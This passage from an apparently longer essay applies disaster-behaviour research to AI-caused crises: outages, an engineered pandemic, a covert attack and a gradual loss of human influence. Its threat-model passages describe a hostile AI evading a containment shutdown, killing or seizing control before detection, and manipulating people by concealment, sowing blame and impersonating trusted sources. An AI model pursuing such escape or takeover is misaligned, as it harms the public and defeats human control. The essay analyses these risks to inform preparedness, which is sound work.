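4. Some of their surroundings still work. New York's ferries took people to a shore with electricity and hospitals, but volunteers with food and vans couldn't get into Mariupol.
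5. They can check what they hear. Twitter users had other photographs to compare during the Nairobi siege, while Israelis under a gag order had no public source to go to.
6. An end is in sight. Mood and mutual support tend to decline over weeks and months as helpers wear out.

The support for these conditions is uneven. The first and third are close to common sense, because nobody can respond to a danger they don't know about or do something impossible. The Chilean survey and interviews support the second, but the fifth depends on a few studies of rumours. The sixth has the weakest support, because researchers have shown that solidarity fades with time, but they haven't shown that people would keep it up if they knew when the crisis would end. Londoners went to work through eight months of bombing without knowing when it would stop.

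The list also leaves out what a place was like beforehand. Inequality, crime and a distrusted police force helped cause the looting on St. Croix, and a city can have the same problems whether a storm or an AI cuts off its power.

Panic flight depends on people thinking that an exit is about to close. Most AI crises would have no such exit. The closest equivalents are probably the last cash in an ATM, the last hospital bed and the last train out of an infected city. People might compete hard for any of these, but competition over cash seldom makes someone leave a child behind.

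### Four kinds of crisis

The table applies the six conditions to four crises that AI could cause. The entries are judgements about a typical case, and a particular event could easily differ.

| Condition | Infrastructure outage | Engineered pandemic | Sudden covert attack | Gradual loss of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People recognize the threat | At once, though not its cause | After days or weeks | Too late to prevent it | Some do, but others see progress |
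| They see a common fate | Usually, less so if someone ordered the outage | Partly, since other people are also the danger | Among survivors, if there are any | Weakly, because some people gain |
| Useful action is within reach | Sharing supplies, checking on neighbours | Isolating, delivering food, nursing | Rescue, if the attack is over | Politics and protest, but little that one person can do |
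| Some surroundings still work | For a few days, or outside the area | Mostly, unless too many workers fall ill | It depends on how much the attacker destroys | Yes |
| People can check claims | Locally | With tests and doctors they trust | Hardly at all | With difficulty |
| An end is in sight | Usually, but not in a shutdown to contain an AI | Not before a vaccine or treatment | No | No |

### An outage, by accident or by order

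The findings hold best for an outage that nobody intended. On 28 April 2025, electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal shortly after midday. Trains stopped, traffic lights went dark, and phones and card payments failed in many places. People gathered around battery radios, and some in Madrid directed traffic at junctions. Power was back almost everywhere by the next morning. These observations come from reporters rather than a survey, and we can't tell from one calm day how people would have behaved in the third week of an outage.

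The findings apply less well as other services fail. Neighbours can share the food in their freezers, but they can't plan for a water failure that the water company doesn't expect. In a 2018 study described by Skinner, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a federal advisory body, warned that a hospital might get its electricity back early and still be unable to work because it had no water or sewage service. It also warned that too little was known about how long different services could run without power.

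A cyberattack could make this worse by starting quietly. The security researcher Emerson Brooking told *Newsweek* that the first stage of a major attack might "look boring", with the attacker entering through a weak system to reach more important ones. Responders might then take more systems offline as a precaution. A minor fault would become serious over several days, and many people would keep treating it as minor. The findings on delay therefore apply as strongly as those on mutual aid.

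Research on crowds applies much less where people have handed decisions over to software. Representative Bill Foster told banking regulators that the country was not prepared for "an agentic AI bank run". According to Banking Dive, he argued that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours. If thousands of depositors let agents manage their money, the agents could all react to one announcement before any depositor had read it, and a run could start without anyone being afraid. A deposit guarantee already in force might still prevent the run if the agents took it into account, but one that officials put together over a weekend would come too late.

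A government might also cut power or networks to contain an AI. Neighbours would probably share food as readily as they do after a storm. But after a storm everyone wants the power back, so improvised repairs help. During a containment shutdown, an engineer who reconnects a town's network so that the clinic can read its records might also reconnect the AI. New groups would still form and take on new tasks, but officials would have to persuade them not to restore power or networks.

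People would find it difficult to accept the hardship of a shutdown because of a danger they couldn't see or check for themselves. They also couldn't expect the shutdown to end on a particular day, because nobody can easily prove that the last copy of an AI is gone. The kind of arguments over blame that produce a corrosive community could start while the power was still off.

### An engineered pandemic

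Most people would be slow to notice an engineered pandemic, even if an attacker released the pathogen in many cities on the same day, because the first patients would seem to have ordinary illnesses. Panic in the strict sense would probably stay rare. Many people might still leave an infected city, as they did in Surat, if they thought another place was safer.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016, about 40 percent of known cases. That death rate makes it a better guide than Covid-19 to the very deadly diseases in AI scenarios, although Ebola doesn't spread through the air as some of those would. Many people at first doubted that the disease existed or suspected the outsiders who came to fight it. In September 2014 residents of Womey, a village in Guinea, killed eight members of a team that had come to explain the disease.

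In and around Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, people had few working hospitals that autumn. Community leaders told the anthropologist Sharon Abramowitz and colleagues how they were organizing quarantines, looking out for new cases and caring for the sick. The interviews show that people can organize against a disease as deadly as Ebola, but not how well these measures worked, because leaders have an interest in describing their communities as capable. More than 500 health workers died of Ebola, and many of their colleagues kept treating patients despite knowing the risk.

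The finding that people look after one another would hold in a pandemic, but helping can spread the disease. People caught Ebola by nursing their relatives and washing the dead for burial, duties they would have abandoned if they had panicked. Often the most useful thing a neighbour can do is leave food at the door and go away. Britain's mutual aid groups learned to do this within weeks, though they had phones and stocked shops.

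The findings on cooperation would apply even less if people knew that someone had made the disease. They would look for a culprit, and some would blame neighbours who shared the suspect's nationality or religion. Muslims in Manchester feared such blame after the bombing there. Anyone able to make one pathogen might also release a second, so even a vaccine wouldn't assure people that the danger was over. If people learned that an AI was responsible, they might instead unite against an enemy that belonged to no nation. There is no evidence on whether they would, and many people would doubt that an AI was responsible.

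### A sudden covert attack

If an AI killed everyone within hours, research on how people behave in disasters would have no bearing on the outcome, but it would be relevant if the attack left many people alive.

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 is a precedent for an attack of the second kind. An air-raid alert had ended that morning, and many people took little notice of the few aircraft overhead. According to John Hersey's *Hiroshima* (1946), 65 of the city's 150 doctors died and most of the others were wounded, while 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses were dead or too badly hurt to work. Survivors helped one another, but many had to leave people in burning ruins, and in 1962 some told the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton that they still felt guilty about it. Lifton could interview only people who had lived another 17 years, so his interviews leave out nearly everyone who was close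 to the explosion.

Help reached Hiroshima from nearby towns, and trams were running again on part of the network within three days. The findings on mutual aid held to some extent even there because the surrounding area still functioned. An attack on every large city at once would leave fewer towns able to help, and an attacker that was still active could also strike the rescuers.

People can do the most about a covert AI attack before it happens, when an employee might report a suspicious system or voters might demand tighter controls. Disaster researchers know something about why people ignore warnings, but they have seldom studied how employees expose secrets.

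### A gradual loss of influence

The findings about panic, rescue and looting would not apply if people slowly handed decisions to AI systems, as in the first half of *What failure looks like*. The findings on delay and disagreement are more useful. People interpret unclear signs as normal, and they get used to a danger that grows in small steps, as Londoners got used to the sirens. They are also likely to disagree about the harm. If a company replaces its managers with AI, it may make more money and its customers may pay less, while only the managers may feel they have lost something. These groups would not see themselves as sharing a common fate, at least until much later.

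Even someone who sees the problem can't do much about it alone. A firm that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to firms that use it, so it has the same reason to use it as Mintz's participants had to pull their cones out early. Only an agreement that also binds the other firms would remove that reason.

People have reached such agreements about slow dangers. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed a treaty to limit the chemicals in 1987. But fairly few companies made these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Many more users profit from AI, and nobody has measured lost human influence as clearly as scientists measured the thinning ozone over Antarctica.

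In this case, worry and organized protest are the most important behaviours. Social movement researchers probably know more than disaster researchers about when protest succeeds, since emergent groups in disasters rarely have to keep going for decades against well-funded opponents.

### Could good behaviour matter against a decisive attack?

If an AI can kill nearly everyone or seize control before anybody knows it is hostile, it doesn't matter whether people are brave, frightened, generous or selfish. Someone who expects this kind of attack could fairly regard most disaster research as a distraction, because it concerns what happens after an impact, and this attack would leave people nothing to decide. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, cooperation even helps the AI.

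This argument holds for a decisive attack, and evidence from floods cannot refute it. But many AI crises would be slower, partial or accidental. If rushed patches caused some of the outages in November 2026, those outages were all three. Deliberate attacks can be partial too. VandeHei and Allen report that hackers have spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food by attacking supermarket refrigerators across Europe, and that Google has identified attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch cyberattacks with no human involved. Such attacks could leave millions of people without money or medicine for a while, and how those people treated one another would affect how many were harmed.

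Even if 99 AI crises in 100 were partial, the remaining one might kill more people than all the others together, which is a good reason to spend more on preventing it than on preparing the public. But it is a weak reason to neglect the other 99, because stored water, battery radios and deposit guarantees cost little compared with the loss of a city and don't interfere with making AI safer.

Partial crises may also affect whether a decisive one happens. A government that has seen its citizens get through a week without power may be quicker to order a necessary shutdown. Citizens who have been through a failure may demand stricter rules, or they may decide after several false alarms that the danger was exaggerated. The public's behaviour could therefore matter before a decisive attack, even if it made no difference during one.

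A capable opponent could also deliberately undermine the six conditions, which accidents affect only by chance. It could conceal the threat, give each group a reason to blame another, cut off communications and impersonate trusted people. If people coped well with ten accidental outages, that would be good evidence that they would cope with an eleventh, but weaker evidence that they would cope with an attack by an AI that had studied their earlier responses.
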